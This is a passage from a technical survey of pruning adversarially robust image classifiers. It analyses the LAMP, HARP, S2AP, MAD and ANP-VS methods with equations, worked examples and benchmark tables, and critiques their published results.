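$$\frac{\|W^{(i)} - \widetilde W^{(i)}\|_F}{\|W^{(i)}\|_F}\; \prod_j \|W^{(j)}\|_F ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The product is the same whichever layer is pruned, so only the fraction matters for the choice. If a layer has already lost all its weights smaller than $u$, the squared fraction for removing $u$ is exactly its LAMP score. Each step therefore removes the weight with the smallest bound on the damage. Labels and attacks play no part in this.

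In a VGG-16 with 3.5 per cent of its weights left, LAMP kept about 79 per cent of the first layer and 62 per cent of the last. At still higher sparsity, it tends towards keeping the same number of weights in every layer. Lee and colleagues note that LAMP's allocation resembles a rule of thumb for ordinary networks, which leaves the first convolutional layer whole and removes at most 80 per cent of the last fully connected one. HARP's allocation is weighted more heavily towards the first and last layers than LAMP's, but the same tendency appears in networks that were not trained for robustness.

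### Does the quota need to be learned?

Piras and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to robust CIFAR-10 networks, once removing the same share from every layer and once using LAMP's share for each layer. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Sparsity | ResNet-18, equal → LAMP | VGG-16, equal → LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39.7 → 42.2 | 35.5 → 40.1 |
| 95% | 37.6 → 39.9 | 32.5 → 37.8 |
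| 99% | 30.0 → 37.0 | 27.5 → 33.1 |

The gain at 99 per cent sparsity on ResNet-18 is 7 points and takes almost no computation. It brings magnitude pruning level with ADMM, which scored 37.2 per cent in the same benchmark, and within two points of HYDRA. Beating magnitude pruning only when both methods use equal shares is therefore weak evidence for a new method. Piras and colleagues found that papers in this field rarely compare their criteria with magnitude pruning.

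The experiment says less about whether learned scores are worth having, because it never combines them with LAMP's shares. Zhao and Wressnegger had already tried that combination. They gave LAMP's shares to ADMM and HYDRA and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD:

| Network | Sparsity | ADMM, equal → LAMP | HYDRA, equal → LAMP | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 42.3 → 48.3 | 45.8 → 50.1 | 50.4 |
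| | 99.9% | 20.6 → 34.1 | 26.3 → 35.9 | 39.4 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 37.5 → 46.4 | 41.5 → 48.0 | 48.7 |
| | 99.9% | 17.5 → 32.4 | 20.6 → 36.0 | 37.4 |

Most of HARP's lead over HYDRA comes from pruning some layers more than others, however the shares are chosen. Using LAMP's shares in HYDRA closes 73 to 94 per cent of the gap. Learning the shares instead adds less than a point at 99 per cent sparsity and 1.4 to 3.5 points at 99.9 per cent. Learned scores still help when the shares are good. HYDRA stays 1.6 to 3.6 points ahead of ADMM when both use LAMP's shares. In HARP's ablation at 99 per cent sparsity, adding learned scores to learned shares raised robust accuracy by 3.7 points on ResNet-18 and 2.0 on VGG-16.

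These gains contradict the conclusion from Heracles that equal shares are nearly the best when pruning single weights. Its search may have missed better allocations. At 99 per cent sparsity, Heracles had to keep at least 0.5 per cent of every layer, so no layer could keep less than half of its equal share. Zhao and colleagues also report that pruning this heavily hindered the search.

The case for learning the quotas is strongest on ImageNet. Using LAMP's shares there lowered HYDRA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.8 to 17.0 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity and from 10.0 to 7.8 per cent at 99 per cent, while HARP improved on HYDRA at both sparsities. LAMP spread the kept weights almost evenly over the layers of ResNet-50, whereas HARP kept more of them in the early layers and the final layer. This may explain the difference, but one architecture is not enough to tell.

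## Making the learned mask less sensitive to small score changes (S2AP)

HYDRA and HARP can keep one weight and prune another with a nearly equal score. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the search for a mask volatile, because a tiny change in the scores can change which weights are pruned and leave a less robust network. Their method, which can be added to any score-based pruning method, trains the scores so that the robust loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. Two of the paper's authors also developed HARP.

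### Why two identical masks can differ in sensitivity

Suppose a layer can keep only two of its three weights. The robust loss is 1.0 if it keeps the first and second, and 1.6 if it keeps the first and third.

| Scores | Weights kept | Loss | Loss after the worst change of 0.01 per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.501, 0.499) | first and second | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| (0.90, 0.60, 0.40) | first and second | 1.0 | 1.0 |

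HYDRA's loss depends only on the mask, so minimizing it doesn't favor either row. In score space, the set of all possible score settings with one dimension per weight, the top row is a sharp minimum because the loss is low there but much higher nearby. The bottom row is a flat minimum, so the loss stays low nearby.

Nearly equal scores are harmless if the weights can replace each other, so a flat minimum doesn't guarantee a stable mask. If the loss were also 1.0 with the first and third weights, both rows would be flat, but the mask in the top row could still change easily.

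### From perturbing weights to perturbing scores

The technique comes from ordinary adversarial training, which tends to overfit. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) describes a run in which a ResNet-18 reached 84 per cent robust accuracy on its training images but only 43 per cent on test images. The gap grew as the robust loss became more sensitive to small changes in the weights. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports the same correlation across many variants of adversarial training.

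Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, trains against the worst small change to the weights as well as to the images:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\nu_l\| \le \gamma\|\theta_l\|}\; R(\theta + \nu) .$$

The change $\nu_l$ to layer $l$ can be at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights. On a dense WRN-34-10 trained with the TRADES loss, AWP raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1 to 56.2 per cent. However, stopping ordinary adversarial training early gave the flattest result that Wu and colleagues compared, but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had not yet learned the training images well.

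S2AP keeps the weights frozen and perturbs the scores instead. With $m(s)$ for the mask that the scores $s$ produce, the problem becomes

$$\min_s\; \max_{\|z_l\| \le \gamma\|s_l\|}\; R\big(\theta \odot m(s+z)\big) .$$

### One update, step by step

1. **Attack the images.** A 10-step PGD attack targets the network with its current mask.
2. **Perturb the scores.** A single gradient step moves the scores in the direction that raises the loss, which gives the perturbation $z$. The gradient is HYDRA's $\theta_j g_j$, again with the straight-through estimator, so this step lowers the scores of useful weights and raises those of harmful ones.
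3. **Limit the perturbation.** If $\|z_l\|$ exceeds $\gamma\|s_l\|$ in any layer, S2AP shrinks $z_l$ to that size.
4. **Compute the gradient at the perturbed scores.** The new gradient comes from the mask $m(s+z)$, and the scores take a step that lowers the loss there.
5. **Restore the scores.** S2AP removes $z$ and keeps only the step.

In the top row of the example, step 2 would push the second weight's score below the third's. This changes the mask and raises the loss, so the gradient in step 4 acts to bring the second weight back. After step 5, the second weight's score is further above the third's than it was before.

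The limit in step 3 is relative to the size of the layer's scores because multiplying them all by ten leaves the mask unchanged. With a fixed limit, training could make the loss look flatter just by scaling up the scores. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ is 0.001. At 90 per cent sparsity, if the scores in a layer follow a bell curve and all move up or down by the same amount, a perturbation of this size replaces about one in a thousand of the kept weights.

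The published algorithm contains a slip in step 5. It subtracts $z$ from scores to which it never added $z$, so each update would leave them displaced by $-z$. The equivalent line in AWP is correct, and for scores it reads

$$s \leftarrow (s + z) - \eta\,\nabla R - z ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient is the one from step 4. Since $z$ points towards higher loss, the printed version would amount to an extra step of ordinary descent. It would probably still train, but it would be closer to HYDRA with larger steps.

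S2AP also simplifies the inner maximum by reusing the attack from step 1, which targets the unperturbed mask, after the mask changes. The loss in step 4 may therefore be lower than a new attack would produce.

The first five of the 20 mask-search passes use ordinary HYDRA or HARP updates as a warm-up, and the perturbation starts in the sixth. Piras and colleagues then fine-tune the kept weights for 100 passes with AWP, using the same $\gamma$, whereas the original methods fine-tune without AWP.

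For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, perturbing the scores increased mask search time from 3.27 to 3.96 hours, or by 21 per cent. The published figure of 17 per cent is the extra time divided by S2AP's total time instead of the original time. For the other networks and datasets, the increase ranges from 6 to 23 per cent. These timings omit the warm-up, so the real overhead is about a quarter smaller. They also omit fine-tuning, where Wu and colleagues put the overhead of AWP at about 8 per cent.

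### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives ResNet-18's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation of the latter. All networks were trained with the TRADES loss, and the dense network has 81.6 per cent clean and 49.4 per cent robust accuracy.

| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.3 / 48.9 ± 0.2 | 81.4 / 50.1 ± 0.2 | 80.7 / 47.6 ± 0.8 | 81.5 / 48.3 ± 0.9 |
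| 90% | 81.6 / 49.5 ± 0.2 | 82.1 / 50.3 ± 0.3 | 80.9 / 46.8 ± 1.3 | 80.9 / 47.3 ± 1.1 |
| 95% | 82.9 / 48.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 / 49.5 ± 0.5 | 80.8 / 43.0 ± 1.4 | 80.1 / 44.2 ± 0.9 |
| 99% | 80.7 / 42.2 ± 0.1 | 81.5 / 43.0 ± 0.4 | 80.5 / 36.1 ± 1.4 | 80.9 / 37.2 ± 1.2 |

With HARP, S2AP gains 0.7 to 1.2 points of robust accuracy, clearly more than the spread in results. With HYDRA, it gains 0.5 to 1.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of HYDRA's own results at every sparsity. Piras and colleagues don't say how many runs the deviations come from, so a significance test isn't possible.

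Across ResNet-18, VGG-16 and WRN-28-4, S2AP is ahead in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, by an average of 0.9 points with HARP and 0.6 with HYDRA. The exception is HYDRA on WRN-28-4 at 99 per cent sparsity, where S2AP is 0.3 points behind. This consistency is better evidence than any single result, because chance alone would rarely produce it.

On SVHN, S2AP leads in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the figures are erratic. The original HYDRA reaches 36.3 per cent robust accuracy on WRN-28-4 at 90 per cent sparsity, 44.0 at 95 and 31.2 at 99. Removing more weights is unlikely to add nearly 8 points, so results must vary by much more than the stated deviations of 0.4 to 0.7. S2AP's largest gain on SVHN (11.2 points, at 99 per cent sparsity) and its largest loss (5.1 points, at 95 per cent) both come from this series.

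S2AP also had an advantage in tuning. Piras and colleagues tried six values of $\gamma$ for each network and dataset at 90 per cent sparsity and chose the one with the highest robust accuracy. The chosen value may have scored highest partly by luck, but they reused it at the other sparsities, where the same luck is less likely to recur.

### How much comes from the mask

The gains in the table combine the effects of a new mask search and of fine-tuning with AWP. AWP alone added 3.1 points to the dense WRN-34-10 with the TRADES loss, more than S2AP gains in any of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, so AWP could account for much of the improvement. The dense ResNet-18 was trained without AWP, so S2AP's lead over it at 80 to 95 per cent sparsity does not show that pruning improves robustness.

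Piras and colleagues partly separate the two by testing the masks before fine-tuning. The table shows S2AP's percentage-point gains in robust accuracy on ResNet-18 before and after fine-tuning.

| Sparsity | HARP, before | HARP, after | HYDRA, before | HYDRA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.67 | +1.24 | +0.42 | +0.75 |
| 90% | +0.18 | +0.87 | +0.65 | +0.51 |
| 95% | −0.61 | +1.21 | +0.06 | +1.26 |
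| 99% | +0.87 | +0.74 | +1.59 | +1.14 |

On average, the gain before fine-tuning is half the gain afterwards. At 95 per cent sparsity, the mask search produces no measurable gain, and the whole gain appears after fine-tuning with AWP.

Overfitting could explain this. At 95 per cent sparsity, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the robust accuracy of HYDRA's ResNet-18 from 45.6 to 43.0 per cent, and AWP is designed to limit such drops. With S2AP's mask and AWP, robust accuracy fell only from 45.6 to 44.2 per cent.

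The pattern is reversed on VGG-16. With HARP at 99 per cent sparsity, S2AP raised the mask's robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 24.2 to 36.4 per cent. After fine-tuning with 100 passes of adversarial training, the gap was only 0.7 points. The better mask would still matter a great deal to someone who could not fine-tune.

The paper doesn't report results for the original masks fine-tuned with AWP or for S2AP's masks fine-tuned without it, both of which a full test would include. The closest substitute is a test on networks with random weights, which had no fine-tuning. On ResNet-18, S2AP gained 0.2 to 0.5 points up to 95 per cent sparsity and lost 1.6 points at 99 per cent.

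Piras and colleagues also compare perturbing the scores with perturbing the weights during mask search. On ResNet-18 before fine-tuning, perturbing the scores gave 1.5 to 2.9 points more robust accuracy than perturbing the weights. But perturbing the weights did worse than no perturbation in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 2.8 points, which accounts for most of the difference.

### Measuring sharpness and mask stability

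The paper measures sharpness partly by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. This eigenvalue was lower with S2AP in most runs. However, the mask changes only in jumps, so the true second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the published values are nonzero only because of the straight-through estimator. They describe how the loss would curve if mask entries could vary continuously, which is not quite the same as how much the loss changes when weights near the pruning cutoff swap in and out of the mask.

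The other, more direct measure is how much the loss rises under the worst perturbation of a given size found around the best scores. For HARP on ResNet-18, at the largest size tested, S2AP reduced this rise by 5 to 8 per cent, for example from 0.221 to 0.203 at 80 per cent sparsity. For HARP on WRN-28-4 at 99 per cent sparsity, the rise was larger with S2AP at all five perturbation sizes. This disadvantage grew with the size, although Piras and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations favour S2AP again in such cases.

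Lower sharpness also doesn't always come with higher robustness. For the original HARP on ResNet-18, the rise in loss is half as large at 99 per cent sparsity as at 80 per cent, but robust accuracy is 6.6 points lower.

To measure mask stability, Piras and colleagues calculate the share of entries in which the mask after pass $t$ differs from the first mask:

$$h_t = \frac{\|m_0 \oplus m_t\|_1}{N} ,$$

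where $\oplus$ gives 1 wherever the two masks disagree and $N$ is the number of weights. The scale depends on sparsity. Two masks with no kept weight in common differ in 40 per cent of their entries at 80 per cent sparsity, but in only 2 per cent at 99. On ResNet-18 and WRN-28-4, S2AP generally reduced $h_t$ once the warm-up ended.

Under this measure, a method that never changed its scores would be perfectly stable but have no advantage over magnitude pruning, because the first mask is close to the magnitude mask. Counting changes between consecutive passes would be a better test of volatility.

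On VGG-16, the original methods often had more stable masks than S2AP, particularly at lower sparsity, but S2AP still improved robust accuracy in all eight CIFAR-10 comparisons. Greater stability therefore can't be the general explanation for its gains. S2AP may work more like a general regulariser. That would fit the results when the training and pruning losses used only clean images, where S2AP raised clean accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons on ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

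### Related methods from 2025 and 2026

C-SAM takes a similar approach to mask stability but uses random changes instead of worst-case ones. He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, give each weight a mask value between 0 and 1 and add random noise to these values during training. For two noisy masks $C_m$ and $C_n$, a stability loss penalises the difference between the predicted probabilities $p$:

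$$L_{\text{stab}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|p_{C_m}(x) - p_{C_n}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

This penalizes a mask change only for the harm it does, so swapping weights that can replace each other incurs no penalty. The best noise level was 0.5, half the range of a mask value. Random perturbations also had to be far larger than worst-case ones to flatten the loss in AWP's experiments.

Removing the stability loss lowered C-SAM's certified accuracy on face photographs from 74 to 68 per cent, with half the weights pruned and no change in ordinary accuracy. The certificate is statistical and covers changes such as a broader smile, not attacks on individual pixels. Certified accuracy was measured on only 100 test images, so the difference is six photographs. Starting from a random mask instead of one based on the trained weights lowered certified accuracy more, to 59 per cent, much as random starting scores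 hurt HYDRA.

Other recent work perturbs the weights while pruning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, penalise sharpness while pruning ordinary networks, without learned scores or attacks. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that a fixed limit on the perturbation becomes too weak as sparsity rises, and multiply the limit by $1/\sqrt{1-\text{sparsity}}$, or about 3.2 at 90 per cent. Their argument averages the perturbation over all weights, including the removed ones. If the same total perturbation is divided among only the remaining weights, each weight's share grows with sparsity, and the correction increases it further. They report better accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions at 80 to 90 per cent sparsity, but did not test adversarial attacks.

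Even if the search were perfectly stable, the mask would still depend on how the method defines importance. *Two is Better than One* (2025) applied several importance measures to the same small network and found that they ranked its nodes and connections differently.

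## Estimating from curvature what each removal costs (MAD)

HYDRA, HARP and S2AP determine which weights matter by adjusting scores over thousands of gradient steps. A much older approach uses the shape of the loss around the trained network to estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight were removed. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) applies this approach to the robust loss. Its method, MAD, removes all the surplus weights in a single step.

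### The classical saliency of a weight

The approach goes back to Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*. When the weights change by a vector $\Delta$, a Taylor expansion approximates the change in the loss as

$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx g^\top \Delta + \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top H \Delta .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A large diagonal entry $h_{jj}$ means the loss curves up steeply as weight $j$ changes. An off-diagonal entry $h_{jk}$ measures how much the effect of changing weight $j$ on the loss depends on weight $k$.

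Le Cun and colleagues simplify this in two ways. They assume that training has converged, which makes $g$ zero, and they ignore the off-diagonal entries, so that the cost of removing several weights is the sum of their separate costs. Removing weight $j$ means $\Delta_j = -\theta_j$, which leaves

$$s_j = \tfrac12\, h_{jj}\,\theta_j^2 .$$

A weight's saliency, half its squared value times the curvature, estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a curvature of 80, and another is 1.0 with a curvature of 0.2. Removing the small weight would raise the loss by about ½ × 80 × 0.01 = 0.4, and removing the large one by about ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. Magnitude pruning would remove the small weight first, even though this would raise the loss about four times as much.

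Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the off-diagonal entries. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the lost one. Minimising $\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ subject to $\Delta_j = -\theta_j$ gives a cost of

$$\tfrac12\,\frac{\theta_j^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}} .$$

If two weights each have a curvature of 2 and the off-diagonal entry is 1.8, they are nearly interchangeable. Removing one with a value of 1 raises the loss by 1.0 according to the diagonal formula, but by only 0.19 if the other weight increases by 0.9 to compensate.

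On a small digit classifier with 2,578 adjustable weights, Le Cun and colleagues found that removing the weights with the lowest saliency raised the training error much less than removing the smallest weights. The saliencies predicted the increase well for the first 800 removals, about 30 per cent of the weights, and underestimated it after that.

### Expanding the robust loss around a masked network

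Lee and colleagues argue that the convergence assumption fails under attack. An adversarially trained network misclassifies about half of attacked images, so they expect the gradient of its robust loss to be nonzero. But a high loss alone doesn't imply a nonzero gradient, since the average gradient can vanish at a poor minimum. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) gives a better reason to doubt the assumption, which is that early stopping often ends the training of ordinary networks before they converge.

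MAD deals with the problem by expanding the loss around a different point. For each training example, it attacks the image and then looks for a mask, with entries anywhere between 0 and 1, that makes the loss on the attacked image as low as possible:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m \in [0,1]^N} L(\theta \odot m,\; x+\delta,\; y) .$$

The search takes 20 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. (The paper's formula puts the attacker's maximum inside this minimum, but its algorithm attacks the image only once, before the search.) At the masked weights $\theta \odot m^*$ the gradient should be close to zero, so the expansion needs only its curvature term. The step from there back to the trained weights is $\theta \odot (1-m^*)$, which gives

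$$\Delta L_{\text{MAD}} = \tfrac12\,\big[\theta\odot(1-m^*)\big]^\top H\,\big[\theta\odot(1-m^*)\big] .$$

This approximates $L(\theta) - L(\theta\odot m^*)$, the amount by which the mask lowered the loss.

The classical saliency measures how much the loss rises when a weight is removed, while MAD's measures how much it rises when a weight that the mask has shrunk is restored to its full value. A weight that the mask doesn't shrink therefore has a MAD saliency of zero. Because MAD prunes the weights with the lowest saliencies first, that weight is among the first pruned, even if the mask kept it because it helps.

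Lee and colleagues interpret a high saliency more loosely, as a sign that small changes to the weight can flip predictions on attacked images. Saliency averaged over many images could indicate this. If masks often shrink a weight, the robust loss is probably sensitive to it, and fine-tuning can still correct its value. But the equations don't establish this, so the support for the ranking is experimental.

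### Making the curvature small enough to compute

For the late VGG-16 layer in the HARP example, the Hessian would have about 5.6 trillion entries. MAD first replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only gradients:

$$F = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^N \nabla L_n\, \nabla L_n^\top ,$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on image $n$ and $N$ is now the number of images. The supplement, *A Relationship between Fisher Information and Hessian*, shows that the two matrices agree if the labels are drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. The formula above uses the correct labels instead, which makes a difference when the network is often wrong, as it is under attack. The masks help by bringing the predictions closer to the labels, but they also shrink the gradients from which $F$ is calculated.

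The next step, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), approximates $F$ for each layer with two much smaller matrices:

$$F \approx Z \otimes A .$$

$A$ describes how the inputs to a filter vary together, and $Z$ describes how the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's output channels vary together. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $Z$ by all of $A$. For the same VGG-16 layer, $A$ has about 21 million entries and $Z$ has 262,144. MAD also sets the off-diagonal entries of $Z$ to zero, which leaves one block $Z_{ii}A$ for each filter $i$. The estimate therefore includes interactions between weights in the same filter but not between weights in different filters.

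Let $\Delta_i$ be the vector of changes to the weights of filter $i$. The saliency of the whole layer is

$$\Delta L_{\text{MAD}} = \sum_i \frac{Z_{ii}}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top A\big] ,$$

and the diagonal entries of the matrix inside the trace give each weight its own share:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{Z_{ii}}{2}\;\Delta_{ij} \sum_k A_{jk}\,\Delta_{ik} .$$

Suppose a filter has weights of 0.5 and −0.4 on two inputs that rise and fall together. Let $Z_{ii}$ be 2, let $A$ have ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and let the mask remove both weights. Without the off-diagonal terms, the weights would score 0.25 and 0.16. With them, the scores fall to 0.07 and −0.02 because the two weights largely cancel. Removing both raises the estimated loss by only 0.05. But the ranking may remove only the weight with the negative score, which raises the estimated loss by 0.16 because the cancellation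 is lost.

### From saliencies to a pruned network

A mask fitted to one attacked image doesn't suit others, so MAD averages the saliencies over the training images. It then removes the weights with the lowest averages, and layers can lose different proportions of their weights. Within fully connected layers, every node loses the same proportion, which prevents an output class from disappearing.

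Lee and colleagues considered pruning in several rounds but decided against it because each round would need a new curvature estimate and the results would depend on the schedule.

Fine-tuning takes 60 epochs of adversarial training, using 10-step PGD with a perturbation bound of 8/255. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of 10 after 30 epochs and again after 45. Early stopping limits overfitting. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes, a single-step attack replaces PGD to save time.

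### Results at 90 per cent sparsity

The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, as percentages. Lee and colleagues ran all the methods in their own setup. WRN-28-10, which has 36.5 million weights, is a wider version of WRN-28-4.

| Network and data | Dense | Magnitude | ADMM | HYDRA | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 / 45.9 | 76.0 / 42.4 | 79.0 / 42.9 | 76.4 / 43.5 | 81.4 / 45.1 |
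| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.2 / 49.4 | 79.4 / 47.8 | 83.4 / 46.9 | 80.9 / 47.6 | 82.7 / 48.2 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.6 / 52.7 | 85.6 / 48.2 | 87.4 / 49.4 | 87.4 / 50.8 | 88.0 / 51.5 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 93.2 / 48.5 | 88.4 / 48.2 | 92.4 / 46.9 | 87.9 / 47.5 | 92.8 / 50.8 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.7 / 50.5 | 90.4 / 51.6 | 93.8 / 48.7 | 90.5 / 51.0 | 93.3 / 53.2 |
| WRN-28-10, SVHN | 94.0 / 52.7 | 91.1 / 51.2 | 94.0 / 52.0 | 91.0 / 54.4 | 93.8 / 55.1 |

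MAD produces the most robust pruned network in all six cases, by 0.4 to 2.6 points over the next best. On CIFAR-10 its network stays within 1.2 points of the dense network, and on SVHN it is more robust than the dense network. The smaller leads could be noise, since the figures include no measure of spread.

MAD looks better under weaker attacks. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it leads HYDRA by 4.4 points under 30-step PGD but only 1.6 under AutoAttack. Some of the published figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack are probably misprints. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports 56.1 per cent for MAD, while the supplement reports 50.2.

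On Tiny-ImageNet, MAD had higher robust accuracy than HYDRA under AutoAttack, with 12.7 per cent versus 11.8 on VGG-16, 15.6 versus 14.2 on ResNet-18, and 17.2 versus 14.5 on WRN-28-10.

### Does the ranking work, and why?

Lee and colleagues tested the ranking by reversing it. The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Weights removed first | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
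|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.5 / 39.7 | 46.3 / 28.4 |
| Highest saliency | 69.6 / 38.7 | 53.2 / 30.1 |
| Lowest saliency (MAD) | 81.4 / 45.1 | 61.5 / 35.0 |

Removing the lowest saliencies first is clearly best, so the scores contain useful information. Removing the highest first should be far worse than random removal, yet it is only one point worse at 90 per cent sparsity and is 1.7 points better at 99 per cent. MAD's 35.0 per cent is also no better than the 36.2 per cent that HYDRA reached at the same sparsity in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, even though their dense VGG-16 was less robust.

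The supplement compares MAD with the two classical methods at 90 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10, again under AutoAttack:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| MAD, diagonal curvature only | 44.6 | 47.0 |
| MAD, one block per filter | 45.1 | 48.1 |

Diagonal curvature alone gives MAD nearly all of its advantage. Including the interactions within filters, which account for most of the mathematics, adds about half a point on VGG-16 and one point on ResNet-18.

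On VGG-16, both classical methods do worse than random removal. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the nonzero gradient of the robust loss, but pruning everything in one step may be just as important. Laurent and colleagues found that Optimal Brain Damage can fail this way on ordinary networks too. When they pruned in one step with no limit on the size of the change, the loss diverged for all five random seeds.

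They also describe a simpler way to handle a nonzero gradient, which is to keep it in the formula:

$$s_j = \Big|{-g_j}\,\theta_j + \tfrac12\, h_{jj}\,\theta_j^2\Big| .$$

The MAD experiments don't include this version, so it is unclear whether the masks are necessary or whether any correction for the gradient would be enough.

### How sensitive the first layers are

Lee and colleagues plotted the saliency of every weight in VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. Saliency peaked in the first layers, which suggests that the robust loss is most sensitive to these weights. HARP's learned quotas also protect the early layers, though they are calculated differently.

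However, part of the peak may come from the K-FAC formula. On a CIFAR-10 image, a filter in VGG-16's first layer is applied at 1,024 positions, and one in the last convolutional layer at only 4. The printed formula sums both $Z$ and $A$ over all positions before multiplying them, so the number of positions is counted twice. If the positions contribute independently, it should be counted only once, and the formula would overstate the first layer's curvature by a factor of 256 relative to the last layer's. Since MAD can remove a larger share of some layers than of others, the error could affect the pruning as well as the plot, unless the code corrects for it.

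### One estimate for many removals

*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) lists the assumptions behind second-order pruning. The change to the weights must be small, and the Hessian must stay constant during that change. Removing several weights at once also requires their correlations to be negligible. MAD relaxes the condition on correlations within each filter, but the other two are hard to defend when pruning removes 90 per cent of the weights at once. In the digit experiment, the prediction began to fail at 30 per cent.

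The usual remedy is to prune in small steps and re-estimate the effect of removing each weight after every step. Laurent and colleagues used up to 140 rounds, which greatly reduced how much pruning worsened the loss. With small steps, ranking weights by $|g_j\theta_j|$ alone preserved the loss about as well as including the curvature term.

HYDRA's score updates use the same product but keep its sign and recalculate it as the mask changes. MAD estimates the effect of removing each weight before it removes any. If two weights in different filters do the same job, MAD may give both a low score and remove both, while HYDRA can restore one after the other is removed.

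MAD also keeps the attack fixed while it calculates the curvature. Like S2AP's reused attack, this can underestimate the pruned network's robust loss.

Even a perfect estimate might not lead to the best pruned network. In Laurent and colleagues' experiments, the criteria that best preserved the loss did not necessarily give better accuracy after fine-tuning. The experiments covered only ordinary networks, but the finding may apply to MAD because it also relies on fine-tuning.

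### The difficulty of reproducing MAD

When Piras and colleagues ran the published code for their benchmark, their CIFAR-10 results were about 5 points lower than the published ones. On SVHN they had to change the training procedure, and the model still often failed to fit. They have no result for four of the six planned SVHN networks.

Much of the gap existed before pruning. Under AutoAttack, their dense VGG-16 reached 40.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 instead of the published 45.9, and their dense ResNet-18 reached 43.5 instead of 49.4. Pruning to 90 per cent sparsity then lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points on VGG-16 and 2.4 on ResNet-18, compared with 0.8 and 1.2 in the original paper. This supports the claim that MAD does little damage at this sparsity more strongly for VGG-16 than for ResNet-18.

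At 99 per cent sparsity, VGG-16 lost 14.4 points in the re-test and 10.9 in the paper, so the weaker starting network explains only part of the difference. Piras and colleagues invited submission of the original checkpoints, the saved weights behind the published results. Testing these would show whether the published accuracies hold up, which would mean the problem lies in retraining the networks.

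## Removing features that shift most under attack (ANP-VS)

HYDRA, HARP and MAD all choose which weights to prune by their effect on the robust loss, which depends only on the network's final scores. But an attack also changes the values in the layers before those scores, some far more than others. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) argues that these internal changes are the main cause of misclassification under attack. Its method, ANP-VS, removes whole neurons and filters while training the network to keep these changes small.

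### How far a feature moves

A feature here means the output of one neuron or one filter. Let $z_{lk}(x)$ be the value of feature $k$ in layer $l$ for a clean image, and $z_{lk}(x+\delta)$ its value for the attacked version. The feature's vulnerability is the average distance between the two:

$$v_{lk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\big\|z_{lk}(x) - z_{lk}(x+\delta)\big\|_1 .$$

The norm adds up absolute differences, because a filter produces many values per image. The vulnerability of the whole network averages first over the $N_l$ features of each layer and then over the layers before the final scores:

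$$V = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-2}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l} v_{lk} .$$

Suppose a layer has two features, each with a single value per image, and the data consist of one cat and one dog:

| | Cat, clean → attacked | Dog, clean → attacked | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5.0 → 3.0 | 0 → 1.0 | (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5 |
| Feature B | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.10 | (0.08 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.08 |

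The layer's average is 0.79. Removing feature A sets its output to zero on both clean and attacked images, so its vulnerability becomes zero and the average falls to 0.04. Removed features still count towards $N_l$, so removing any feature lowers $V$.

### Separate losses for the weights and the mask

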